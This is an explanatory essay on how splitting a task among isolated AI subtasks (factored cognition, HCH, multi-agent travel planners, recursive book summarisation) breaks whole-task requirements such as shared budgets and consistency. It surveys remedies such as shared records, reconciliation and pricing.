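# Whole-task requirements and conflicting choices when the parts of a task are answered separately

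## Why answers that are each acceptable can fail together

Task decomposition means splitting a large question or job into smaller ones, giving those to separate people or AI systems, and combining the results. Companies run projects this way, and developers now build AI systems this way too. For example, one language model plans the work, several others do the parts, and the first assembles what they produce. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, also took an interest in decomposition because someone who cannot judge a long and difficult piece of machine work may still be able to judge it in small steps.

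Answering the parts of a task separately has a weakness that better workers do not fix, because some requirements apply only to the whole. A trip has one budget even if different people plan different days, and a book with six authors should read as one book. Each contributor can hand in work that any reviewer would accept, and the combined result can still go over budget or contradict itself.

### The tree of subquestions

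The alignment version of the idea starts from a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, an organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer, which is enough for many questions but not nearly enough for one in a field of physics they have never met. Suppose the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has only fifteen minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy then gets 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 workers two layers down and a million three layers down, and none of them thinks for longer than fifteen minutes.

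Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for mechanisms that break reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks for contributors who don't know the big picture. These tasks form a tree. The root is the person or model that splits the task and assembles the answers (other writers use "coordinator", "lead" or "manager"). A branch is one part of the split task, answered without access to the other parts. It may split its own subquestion and act as the root of a smaller tree.

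In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) takes the same structure to its limit. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it the best precise specification then available of a human's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but a system trained to predict what a human would say after consulting that same system would approximate it.

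A reader asked how the recursion ever ends, since a Hugh who only passes the question along makes no progress. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested a workable strategy in the comments under Christiano's post, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down proves one of them directly and sends the proof up. Vaniver noted that messages travel mainly up and down the tree, and that the copies could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different places.

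The repeated lemma wastes effort but does no other harm, because a proof is valid whichever copy found it. Incompatible conventions, however, can cause errors. Mathematicians disagree about whether the natural numbers start at 0 or 1, and both are acceptable. Suppose the Hugh on lemma A starts at 1 and proves his result for all natural numbers, while the Hugh on lemma B starts at 0. The Hugh at the top reads both and may well apply A's result to 0, where nobody has proved it. The starting point is an open choice point, meaning that several answers are acceptable taken alone, but the branches must choose compatibly. If neither copy mentions his convention, each has made an implicit choice.

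### Why the branches work apart

Designers of these systems mostly isolate the branches, giving each one its own subquestion but not the work of the others, although letting every branch read all the work would be an obvious response to conflicting answers.

One reason to isolate the branches is that it saves time and reading. A worker with fifteen minutes cannot read ninety-nine other reports and also do the job, and a language model can process only so much text at once. Isolated branches can also all run at the same time, but some of that speed is lost as soon as one branch has to wait for another's decision.

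Isolation also keeps the original question from influencing the answers to its parts. The classic experiment is in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning in one pass and then answers. With factored decomposition, it first lists subquestions. Separate calls to the model then answer the subquestions that do not depend on any other, and each call contains only its own subquestion. The model revises the list, copying earlier answers into later subquestions where needed, and repeats the cycle until it is ready to answer the original question. The researchers also tested an intermediate method, in which the model writes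 and answers subquestions in a single context.

To measure bias, they put misleading cues in the prompt, such as a user suggesting an answer. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought, 16.0 with the halfway method, and only 3.6 with factored decomposition. Protection against the cue therefore came with the separate contexts, since writing out subquestions gave none by itself.

Without misleading cues, chain of thought reached 86.0% accuracy, single-context decomposition 85.6%, and factored decomposition 81.8%, so moving the subquestions into separate contexts went with a loss of nearly four points. A context that leaves out a misleading cue can also leave out something useful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also mention that the model sometimes failed to phrase a subquestion so that a reader without context could answer it, which they addressed by adding examples to the prompt. The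 model is several generations old, and the size of these gaps may not carry over to current models.

Each of those questions had a single correct answer, so we can learn little from the experiment about choices that have to match. But even such questions can leave choices open. One test question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The natural split is one branch per band. Because bands change members, one branch could count the founding line-up while the other counts the latest one. Both counts would be correct, but comparing them at the root would be meaningless.

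The remaining reason for isolation, and the one that matters most to alignment researchers, is that if a branch needed only its subquestion to produce an answer, an overseer needs only the subquestion and the answer to judge it. Judging one branch's answer without looking at the others is called a local check. Ten thousand overseers could check ten thousand branches, and none of them would have to understand the whole task. The plan works if answers that all pass their local checks are also good as a set.

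### When local checks are enough

Suppose a task has *n* branches, and branch *i* can give any answer from a set *A*ᵢ. Let *R* be the set of combinations (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) that are acceptable as a whole. A local check on branch *i* uses only *a*ᵢ and approves some subset *L*ᵢ of *A*ᵢ. The combinations that pass every local check therefore form the product *L*₁ × … × *L*ₙ, which contains every way of picking one approved answer per branch. So local checks can approve all the acceptable combinations and no others only when *R* is itself a product of separate sets, one per branch. Otherwise, the task has a global constraint, which is a requirement on the combination of answers that no single branch can satisfy or check alone.

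The smallest example has two branches, each choosing which side of the road one driver uses. Either side is acceptable on its own, so a local check has to pass both. This allows four pairs: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The drivers collide head-on in left-right and right-left, so *R* contains only left-left and right-right. No set of allowed sides for the first driver, combined with a separate set for the second, gives exactly those two pairs.

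One can test whether a real task has this problem by taking two complete solutions that both work and replacing one branch's answer in the first with the same branch's answer from the second. If *R* is a product, every such hybrid also works, so a single failure shows that *R* is not a product. For example, left-left and right-right both work for two drivers, but switching one driver's choice from left to right in the first solution causes a crash.

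Even a perfect checker who reviews each part separately, with unlimited time and expertise, will approve both the driver on the left and the driver on the right, because each choice is acceptable on its own. Hiring better reviewers for each part therefore doesn't solve the problem.

A designer can settle for only part of *R*. If everyone is told to keep left, each local check permits only one answer, and the product of the checks lies inside *R*. This rules out right-right, which is no real loss. Dividing a quantity this way rules out more useful options. If two branches share 100 units of money and each is capped at 50, they cannot overspend together, but a perfectly good split of 70 and 30 is forbidden. If each possible division is treated as a point in space, including those that leave money unspent, equal caps keep half of the permitted region for two branches and *n*!/*n*ⁿ of it for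 *n* branches, which is about 0.04% for ten. No other set of fixed caps keeps more. This figure overstates the practical damage, because many of the lost divisions are ones that no planner would want, but it does show how much depends on setting the caps well.

### Three kinds of shared matter

The budget and the side of the road differ in an important way, and a third kind of shared matter differs from both.

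A budget is a limited quantity that the branches divide, usually money but sometimes a word limit or a computer's memory. The branches do not need to use equal amounts, and usually should not, because some parts of a job need more than others. Only their total has to stay within the limit. If ten branches share a budget of 100 and each uses 15, they exceed it by half even though their choices match.

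A style is a choice where any option will do as long as every part of the task uses the same one. Examples are spelling conventions, file formats and the look of a game. If one coding agent builds the scenery for a Flappy Bird clone and another builds the bird, their styles may clash. No option is the correct one, so the choice can be made by coin toss rather than by research.

All the answers may also depend on the same assumptions about the world. If ten analysts each write one chapter of an economic forecast and need a figure for population growth, their figures should match, much as their spelling should. But the figure can also be wrong, and ten chapters that use the same wrong number will pass any test of consistency. Differences between the figures can also be useful, unlike differences in spelling. If three analysts look up the growth rate separately and find three different numbers,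 the root learns that the number is uncertain. If the root had given them all one figure at the start, the chapters would agree, but it would not have learned this.

### How quickly implicit choices add up

Even when most unstated choices have an obvious default, competent branches that usually take it can still conflict if there are many of them. Suppose each of ten branches takes the default with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten take it is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. If the task contains five such choices, independent of one another, the chance that all ten branches take the default on all five is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For that chance to be 90%, each branch would have to take the default about 99.8% of the time at every choice.

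The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the branches choose independently. Copies of one model share its tendencies, so they may well depart from the default together or not at all. With 90% per branch, the chance that all ten take the default on a single choice could in principle be as high as 90%, if they always depart together, or as low as zero, if exactly one departs every time. The 35% illustrates how the probabilities multiply and is not an estimate for any particular system.

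Ten branches making five choices each make fifty choices, and on average only five of those depart from the default. A nearly certain failure of the whole can therefore come from a few local deviations, each of which might take a minute to repair. Finding them is harder. If the branches had listed their choices, someone could check the list for inconsistencies, but when choices are left implicit, the only way to notice one may be to read two answers side by side. Comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten branches, 1,225 for fifty, and 4,950 for a single layer of 100 assistants. At one minute per pair, comparing the answers from fifty branches would take about twenty hours.

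Checking every pair of answers can still miss a conflict. Suppose three branches share a budget of 100 and each spends 40. Any two branches spend 80, which is within the limit, but all three together spend 120, which exceeds it.

### Four remedies

People who build or study such systems have four main ways to deal with this.

A shared specification is a text or record that the root gives to every branch and that settles choices or assumptions in advance. Examples include the rule "Everyone keeps left" and a table of spending caps.

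After the branches have finished, a person or a model does a reconciliation pass, checking the answers for conflicts and revising them until they are consistent with each other.

A consistency re-query means asking the same question again in a separate context, or asking a logically related one, and comparing the answers. Cross-examination in debates between AI systems relies on this principle. Re-querying is good at exposing a choice that could have gone either way, but it will not catch an overspent budget, because a branch that spent 40 will correctly report 40 both times.

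An integration check tests the assembled result as a whole, for instance by adding up the bill or running the finished program. It is the most direct of the four because it tests whether the combination lies in *R*. A failed check does not settle which answer should change, since each may be acceptable on its own, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

### The branch that has left the room

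Steve Byrnes, who wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, raised an objection in an online comment that applies to all four remedies. Byrnes pictures understanding as a large collection of routines that run in parallel, most of them idle, each ready to interrupt when something relevant to it appears. His example is the rule of thumb that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is sometimes false, but a programmer can rely on it because one piece of knowledge interrupts when a file path appears in the code, and another when the program calls a system library.

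Byrnes argues that a good meeting works the same way. Someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea they tried last week without success, and then speaks up at once. In factored cognition, the participant presents a report and leaves, so they can't speak up if it becomes relevant an hour later. Byrnes called himself cautiously pessimistic about the approach for that reason.

A branch that implicitly chose Windows-style file paths has, in some sense, the information about what would break its code. It had no reason to include that information in its answer because its subquestion didn't mention the Mac. By the time the two halves of the program are combined, the branch has returned its code and is no longer running.

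Rafael Harth, who wrote the post Byrnes was commenting on and a series on factored cognition, replied that a problem is not necessarily unsolvable. He had come to similar conclusions, though, and later in the series he described a related loss. A branch can ask a subquestion whose answer matters more to the whole task than the question the branch was given. That answer never reaches the root, which receives only the finished answer to the original question. Harth also argued that people find good subquestions by going back and forth between asking and answering, and that working out how to split a problem may be most of the work of solving it. If he is right, that counts against relying on a shared specification alone, because the root has to write it before the branches begin, and some of the open choice points will only become apparent well into the work.

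One version of HCH makes the copies less isolated. A Hugh can go back to the same copy several times, and a message can contain a pointer to another copy that has already worked on something relevant. Christiano was asked what a tree ten levels deep could do if each person had one day and ten queries. He guessed that, with such pointers, it could roughly start out ignorant of calculus and work its way up to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days of work. Harth accepted that pointers help with the missing context, but not with his other worries about HCH. Pointers let the root go back to the branch that knew about file paths, but only if the root has some reason to suspect that file paths are the problem.

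## One travel budget divided among separately planned days

Planning a holiday is a convenient test of a shared budget because the trip splits into days and a program can add up the cost. Much of the research uses TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Jian Xie and colleagues with 1,225 requests for trips in the United States. The trips last three, five or seven days, for one to eight people, on budgets from $900 to $23,800. An AI system has to name the transport, hotels, restaurants and sights for each day, and a program then checks the itinerary against 13 constraints. Eight are common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The other five come from the traveller's request and include the budget and the type of room. An itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint that applies to it.

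If a separate branch plans each day, several of the 13 constraints become global. The branches must divide one budget. Their means of transport must match, because the benchmark forbids combining flights with driving one's own car, although either is fine for the whole trip. But they must choose different restaurants and sights, which is hard for copies of one model because each may well pick the same highly rated restaurant.

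### A locked record of what the days have spent

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) describe a system they built for this benchmark that uses one language model in every role. With one prompt, the model acts as the root, which they call the coordinator. With other prompts, it plans the individual days, each of which is a branch. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests.

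The coordinator reads the request, picks cities from a database, and assigns each day a city, a role (such as departure, full stay or return) and a budget hint. The hints add up to no more than the total budget. A departure day gets a weight of 0.7 and a return day 0.5. If a full day counts as 1, those two days receive about 29% of the budget on a five-day trip. Bui and colleagues observe that they typically use 40–50%, because flights are expensive. A day may exceed its hint as long as the whole trip stays within budget, which reduces the harm from this mismatch.

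Each branch then searches for flights, rooms and restaurants in its own context, without access to the other days' searches or reasoning. Up to three branches run at once. The branches share a record of the money committed so far, the restaurants and sights already taken, and the means of transport for the trip.

A branch uses the record through two operations. "Check" tests whether a proposed booking fits the remaining money and repeats no venue, without changing the record. "Commit" runs the same test and, if the booking passes, records it in the same step. A lock lets only one branch use the record at a time. Without it, two branches could each read a balance of $500 and each book a $400 day. When a commit fails, the branch receives an error that names the type of problem, such as an exceeded budget or a duplicate venue, and tries again.

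One printed example is a three-day trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford, Illinois, for one person with $1,700. The day 1 planner finds a flight for $474, takes the cheapest of four rooms at $210, and skips all meals because the benchmark doesn't require them on a travel day. The total is $684, which leaves $1,016 for the other two days, whose planners are not told how the day 1 planner reached that figure.

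The record therefore makes the branches slightly less isolated and serves as an integration check before every booking instead of once at the end. It covers only what a program can check by adding up costs or comparing names. The branches still have to check that the route makes sense, the restaurants serve the right cuisine, and a hotel accepts such a short stay.

A correct record guarantees that the committed total stays within the budget, but not that every day gets a plan. Money goes to whichever branch commits first, so the last branch may not have enough left to book any bed. If so, it returns "infeasible" with the type of problem (budget, time or availability) and an estimate of the shortfall. The system then cancels the other branches and restores the record saved before they started. The coordinator receives the reply and draws up a new assignment. After three rounds without success,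 the system returns its best-scoring attempt.

This bargaining, as Bui and colleagues call it, moves no money from one day to another, although they describe it as a way to re-allocate resources. The feedback to the coordinator explicitly rules out redistributing the budget, so the coordinator changes the cities, the route or the transport. In one example, a group of eight had $6,500 for three days in Maryland and needed lodging that accepted children under 10. The day 2 planner failed in Baltimore, so the coordinator moved the trip to Salisbury, and the second round succeeded.

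The Baltimore planner's feedback listed ten execution errors and an availability problem. If the planner had noticed that a longer stay would make more hotels available, the reply had no field for saying so, and the system would have cancelled the round before the coordinator could use the information. Byrnes's worry about the participant who hands in a report and leaves also applies here.

### What the record and the coordinator contribute

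For comparison, Bui and colleagues trained a second system that plans the whole trip in sequence in a single context. It used the same model (Qwen3-8B), training method, training requests and search tools. On the 1,000 test requests, the split system produced a fully valid itinerary 52.65% of the time and the sequential one 43.98%, averaged over four random seeds. The split system's results hardly varied between seeds. The sequential planner's ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, so its best run came close to the split system. On the hardest third of the requests, the split system led by only 3.4 points, 29.3% to 25.9%.

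The sequential planner overspent even though it had the budget and all its earlier purchases in one context, so splitting a task is not the only cause of overspending. On five-day trips it satisfied the budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5, while the split system still satisfied it 91% of the time on day 5. Bui and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing pile of search results, which they think draws the model's attention away from the limit stated at the start. That may be right, but compliance could also fall simply because spending accumulates. Once the total passes the limit it stays over, and an expensive first day leaves less for every later day, even if the model still attends to the limit.

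They also removed parts of the split system one at a time and tested what was left on the 180 validation requests.

| Version | Fully valid itineraries | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.78% | |
| Without the shared record | 43.2% | −9.58 |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8% | −12.98 |
| Without bargaining | 48.9% | −3.88 |

The sequential planner scored 45.56% on the same requests. Planning the days separately without a shared record was therefore no better than planning the trip as a whole, and perhaps a little worse, though the difference is well within the sequential planner's variation between runs. In this experiment, splitting the trip helped only when combined with the shared record.

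Without the record, the most visible problem was repeated restaurants, which rose from 7.7% to 34.1%. About 82% of the duplicates were rated at least 4.5 stars, as one would expect when copies of one model all look for the best restaurant in town. Budget violations also rose, but only to 12.5%.

Budget violations rose most without the coordinator, to 28.4% of plans, compared with 4.1% for the full system. Another 24.9% of plans without the coordinator left more than $500 unspent. On tight budgets, the version without a coordinator chose expensive cities such as New York 41.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% with one. I suspect choosing an affordable city matters more here than the hints, since hints can't lower hotel prices in an expensive city.

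Removing bargaining made little difference overall, but on the hardest third of the validation requests it cut the share of valid itineraries from 36.8% to 22.4%. With bargaining, 176 of the 180 requests reached a round in which no day planner reported a problem, yet just over half of the finished itineraries were valid. "Feasible" replies from every day planner are therefore weak evidence that the whole trip is valid.

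Some of the detailed figures conflict. Bui and colleagues attribute 45% of failures to the budget in one place and 34.0% in another. The lower figure comes from 68 of 200 failures they examined by hand, while an appendix gives 45% as the share for ReAct, an older type of agent, so the two figures may describe different systems. Other mismatches are harder to explain. One appendix table puts the system's budget compliance on the validation set at 71% and another at 95%. The version without a coordinator still had the shared record, yet 18.7% of its plans overspent by more than 10%, which the record should have made impossible. The main comparison doesn't depend on these numbers, but they leave it unclear how well the record kept plans within budget.

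### Splitting by subject instead of by day

In *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025), Lu, Lu and colleagues divide the same trips by category instead of by day. One branch plans the transport for every day, another the accommodation, a third the sights and a fourth the meals. This changes which constraints are global. A single branch now chooses all the restaurants, so it can avoid repeats by itself, and a local check will catch any it misses. The budget still spans all four branches, and the sights branch now depends on the transport branch, because the sights have to be in cities the trip visits.

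The four branches share no running record. Instead, each prompt includes a warning that other subtasks exist and an instruction to spend the minimum necessary, leaving as much as possible for them. Each branch returns at least two plans. A merging model tries the possible combinations of these plans, first joining transport with sights, then adding accommodation and finally meals. A program tests each result, and if a constraint fails, the model receives the failed constraint and revises, up to ten times.

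With the model Qwen2.5-32B, 58.9% of the itineraries on the validation set were fully valid. Removing the warning reduced this share to 49.4%, with the clearest losses in meeting the budget and hotels' minimum stays. The share was 46.1% when the merger could use only the first plan from each branch, and 20.0% without the checking and revision.

Their comparison with an undivided planner is cleaner in one respect than HiMAP-Travel's, because both planners used the same checks. LLM-Modulo, which writes the whole itinerary at once and revises it against those checks, reached 36.7%. The remaining 22-point gain came from splitting and merging. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the split system reached 87.2%.

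This design's result can't be compared directly with HiMAP-Travel's 53%, because Lu and colleagues gave the models all the necessary travel data in advance, whereas HiMAP-Travel had to search for it. They also adapted their checks from the benchmark's own scoring code, so their system could in effect score its plan and correct it before submitting it.

Trying every combination takes much more computation as the number of branches grows. Four branches with two plans each give 16 combinations, but ten branches with three plans each give 59,049. The warning protects the budget, but it does so by making every branch spend less, including the one where extra money would improve the trip most. TravelPlanner gives no credit for a better trip, so an itinerary with the cheapest bed in town every night can pass even if the traveller has $5,000 to spend.

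### Itineraries that are nearly right

An itinerary can meet almost every constraint and still be useless. HiMAP-Travel's test itineraries met 94.6% of the eight common-sense constraints on average, but only 67.0% of the itineraries met all eight. That is close to the 64% expected if meeting each constraint were independent of meeting the others.

The gap is wider on harder trips. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to schedule trips minute by minute, with real prices, opening hours and travel times, in 120 tasks, each in Chinese and English. Its composite score averages the marks for common sense and for the traveller's personal requirements. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, had the best composite score at 85.8, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were correct in every respect. In 80 failed trips by Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers counted 101 global failures,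 such as overlapping activities or a monotonous choice of restaurants, more than any other kind.

By March 2026, the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page showed Claude Opus 4.6 getting 61.5% of trips fully correct, far more than GPT-5.2, although it satisfied slightly fewer requirements on average (its composite score was 83.2, lower than GPT-5.2's). Weaker models still get few trips fully correct despite fairly high composite scores. In *HyperMCTS* (September 2026), Qwen3.6-27B had a composite score of 74.2 but got 10.4% of trips correct. A method that searches through many possible plans raised that share to 33.8%.

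None of these planners had divided the trip among isolated branches, so a planner can fail a whole-task requirement even when it sees the whole trip. The budget may be becoming less of an obstacle for the strongest models, though. When TravelPlanner appeared, an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 solvable trips in July 2026. The median model produced a fully valid itinerary for 6.6% of them and GPT-5.6 for 46.2%. GPT-5.6 satisfied the budget, and each of the other dimensions except one, on at least 86.7% of the trips where that dimension applied.

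The exception was travellers' unstated needs, which GPT-5.6 met only 46.3% of the time. An elderly traveller, for example, needs hotels and sights with suitable facilities. Such needs would also be difficult for a split system to meet. If the root sends out only "find a hotel in Boston for Tuesday", the branch doesn't receive the information that the guest is 85, and a local check on the hotel won't show whether its facilities are suitable for that guest.

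### Setting a price instead of a limit

Operations researchers studied how to divide a shared resource long before language models existed. In 1960, George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method for large linear problems that sets prices centrally for shared resources and solves separate subproblems using those prices. In 1963, Hugh Everett showed that a similar use of prices works for a much wider class of problems, including those with choices that come only in whole units. Neither of the two travel systems above uses prices, but a small example shows what they can do.

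Three branches each plan one day of a trip with a total budget of 300. Each option has a cost and a value, which is a score for how good that day would be.

| | Cheapest option | Middle option | Most expensive option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | cost 60, value 5 | | cost 160, value 15 |
| Day 2 | cost 60, value 5 | cost 100, value 8 | cost 160, value 9 |
| Day 3 | cost 60, value 5 | cost 80, value 8 | cost 160, value 9 |

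If every branch takes its most valuable option, the trip goes over budget at 480. Capping each day at 100 fixes the overspending, but it limits day 1 to its cheapest option and days 2 and 3 to their middle ones, for a total value of 21. The cap leaves 60 unspent and rules out the expensive option for day 1, which is the best purchase available.

With a shared record, the result depends on the order in which the branches commit. Suppose each branch commits the most valuable option that it can still afford. If day 1 goes first, then day 3, then day 2, they spend 160, 80 and 60, and the total value is 28. If day 2 goes second instead, it takes its option for 100, which leaves 40, too little for any of day 3's options. Two of the six possible orders end this way, and the other four give values of 28, 22, 22 and 19. A rollback would rescue the failed trips, but it would not improve the trip worth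 19, because no branch reports a problem.

With a price, the root gives the branches a number λ instead of setting a limit for each day. Branch *i* then picks the option *x* with the largest value of *v*ᵢ(*x*) − λ*c*ᵢ(*x*), where *v*ᵢ is value and *c*ᵢ is cost. At a price of 0.08, the cheap option for day 1 scores 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and the expensive one scores 15 − 12.8 = 2.2, so the branch picks the expensive one. For day 2, the cheapest option scores 0.2, the middle one 0 and the most expensive −3.8, so the branch picks the cheapest. For day 3, the scores are 0.2, 1.6 and −3.8, so the branch picks the middle option. The three choices cost exactly 300 in total and have a total value of 28.

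The root can find this price without seeing the options. It can start at zero, ask each branch only for the cost of its choice, and raise the price while the total exceeds the budget.

| Price | Day 1 spends | Day 2 spends | Day 3 spends | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 480 | 33 |
| 0.015 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 400 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 100 | 80 | 340 | 31 |
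| 0.08 | 160 | 60 | 80 | 300 | 28 |
| 0.12 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 200 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 15 |

The branches stay isolated from each other, and their combined plan is the best that 300 can buy. Each branch maximizes its value minus 0.08 times its cost, so their choices together maximize total value minus 0.08 times total cost. A plan with more total value at no higher cost would exceed that maximum, so no such plan exists. Everett's result generalizes this argument. It shows that, at any positive price, no other combination of the branches' options gives more total value without spending more than they do.

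Now suppose the budget is 240. The branches spend 300 at prices just below 0.1 and 200 at prices just above it. At exactly 0.1, day 1's two options are equally good, so the total is either 200 or 300, depending on which one is chosen. No price makes the branches spend 240. The best plan within the budget has a value of 21 and costs exactly 240, with 60 spent on day 1, 100 on day 2 and 80 on day 3. The branches do not choose this plan at any price because the day 2 branch spends 100 only when the price is 0.075 or lower, and at those prices the day 1 branch spends 160.

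The jump comes from day 1, which can spend 60 or 160 but nothing in between. If it could buy 40% of the expensive option and 60% of the cheap one, the plan would cost exactly 240 and have a value of 22. Dantzig and Wolfe's method uses such mixtures, which work for litres of oil but not for hotel rooms, since a room can't be bought in fractions. Even without mixtures, the price of 0.1 shows that no plan within 240 can have a value above 22, so the affordable plan at 200, with a value of 18, is at most 4 short of the best. If the root then offers the leftover 40 to the branches, day 2 can use it to move up to its middle option, which raises the plan's value to 21. That is the best plan in this example, but such a repair won't always find the best one.

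Prices also work only if all the branches measure value on the same scale, a weakness that matters for language models. Suppose the planner of day 2 doubles all its scores. At a price of 0.08, it now takes the option for 100, and the trip costs 340. To get back within budget, the root has to raise the price past 0.1, and day 1 then gives up its expensive option. On the original scale, the value of the trip falls from 28 to 21. The scoring scale is itself an open choice point, and a branch that scores generously draws money away from days where it would add more value. A shared specification could describe what a score of 5 or 10 means, but whether models would apply it consistently across separate contexts would have to be tested.

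Prices also don't help much when branches have to choose differently. The root could put a surcharge on the best restaurant so that only one day books it. But if the branches are copies with the same preferences and the same alternatives, they will either all book it or all skip it, depending on the surcharge. A record of venues already taken easily prevents this.

With a budget of 240, returning several plans per branch, as Lu and colleagues' system does, would be more useful than a price. The three days have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, and a root with all the costs and values can pick the best. Ten days with three options each have 59,049 combinations, which is still manageable if costs are whole numbers. The root adds one day at a time and keeps only the most valuable plan for each possible total cost. With a budget of 300, that takes at most about 9,000 additions. This shortcut works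 only if nothing but the budget connects the days. If the days also can't share restaurants, the root can't compare partial plans by cost and value alone and must also track which restaurants each one uses.

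## Reading and writing long texts in separate parts

Like a travel plan with a budget, a long text has requirements that apply to all its parts together. A program can check the budget by adding up the costs, but most requirements on a long text are harder for a program to check, and a reader may notice a violation only by remembering page 40 while reading page 300.

The parts have to be consistent about who did what. If Anna becomes treasurer in chapter 2, she can't apply for the job in chapter 9 unless she lost it in between. The parts also shouldn't repeat each other, which is as hard for isolated writers as choosing different restaurants was for the day planners, because each writer may open with the same background. The parts need the same tone and a similar level of detail. Their writers also need a shared view of what matters, because a detail's importance depends on the rest of the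 text. Someone who has only the page with the stopped clock can't tell whether the clock is decoration or part of the murderer's alibi.

Swapping the fifth chapters of two good drafts of the same novel would probably spoil both drafts, so checking the chapters one at a time can't be enough to judge a draft.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large experiment on splitting up books, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Paul Christiano, who had proposed HCH, was a co-author, and the team was more interested in oversight than in books. Anyone who judges a summary of a whole novel has to read the novel first, and the team estimated that collecting training data that way would cost over 50 times as much per example as splitting the novels up.

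GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20 texts, and usually needed two more rounds to produce a single summary of the book.

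A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without what came before it. Wu and colleagues therefore also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, in order, as many as would fit. After the passage and some space for the answer, there was room for about ten full-length summaries, so near the end of the book the model received only a small share of the preceding material. They also tried giving it earlier text from the book unsummarised, but this worked worse, which they attributed to the small context window.

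This makes the branches less isolated, but each one still has no information about what happens later in the book and can't start until the summaries before it are finished.

Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized. Higher up the tree, that text was other summaries rather than the book itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each summary separately, so a passage summary received no reward for improving the book summary.

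For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones. The book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Some of the loss may also come from parts that were fine by themselves but didn't fit together, and the ratings can't separate the two causes.

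The researchers concluded that the book summaries lacked coherence and often resembled a list of events. For example, a version of the model that had only learned to imitate human summaries wrote nine summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. In the best-rated one, two of the eight sentences are about a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. The summary doesn't explain who she is, and it leaves out the election victory and the health care reform. Two sentences about Laura may well be appropriate in a summary of the passage where she appears.

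In another example, a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. A rater who saw only the passage could easily have approved the summary, since a proposal is a natural reading of those words.

Some important matters are also spread too thinly to appear in any branch's summary. If resentment between two characters builds up through forty small remarks, each remark may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, and the model at the top then receives no information about the resentment. Wu and colleagues raise this case, along with mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only at the end. Better summaries of the individual passages wouldn't help much, because a good summary would usually leave out one small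 remark.

Where the program cut the book also considerably changed the final summary, even when the model's output involved no randomness. Cutting the book in different places, summarising it again and seeing which claims change may therefore be a consistency check that needs little compute. The marriage proposal might disappear from the summary if the new passage included the dance. The resentment would probably still be missing, because every set of cuts would scatter it across passages.

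### Merging separate summaries or updating one

Developers kept using the tree without the training method, because they found that newer models could follow it from written instructions alone. LangChain, a widely used programming library, includes a version called "map-reduce" and an alternative called "refine", in which the model reads the book in order and keeps rewriting one running summary.

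One would expect the running summary to be more coherent, since the model always has an account of what has happened so far. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, also expected this and tested it on 100 books from the preceding year, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have memorised summaries of them. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways. In the merging version, it summarised each piece of the book without seeing the earlier ones, but it did see some earlier merged summaries when it combined the summaries of the pieces.

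Four professional proofreaders then marked every confusing spot and wrote a question about it, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When the proofreaders later judged whether marked spots, including each other's, were confusing, they agreed with about 80% of the human marks.

| Problems per 100 sentences | Running summary | Merged summaries |
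|---|---|---|
| Person or thing not explained | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event not explained | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Reason or motive missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in the story | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
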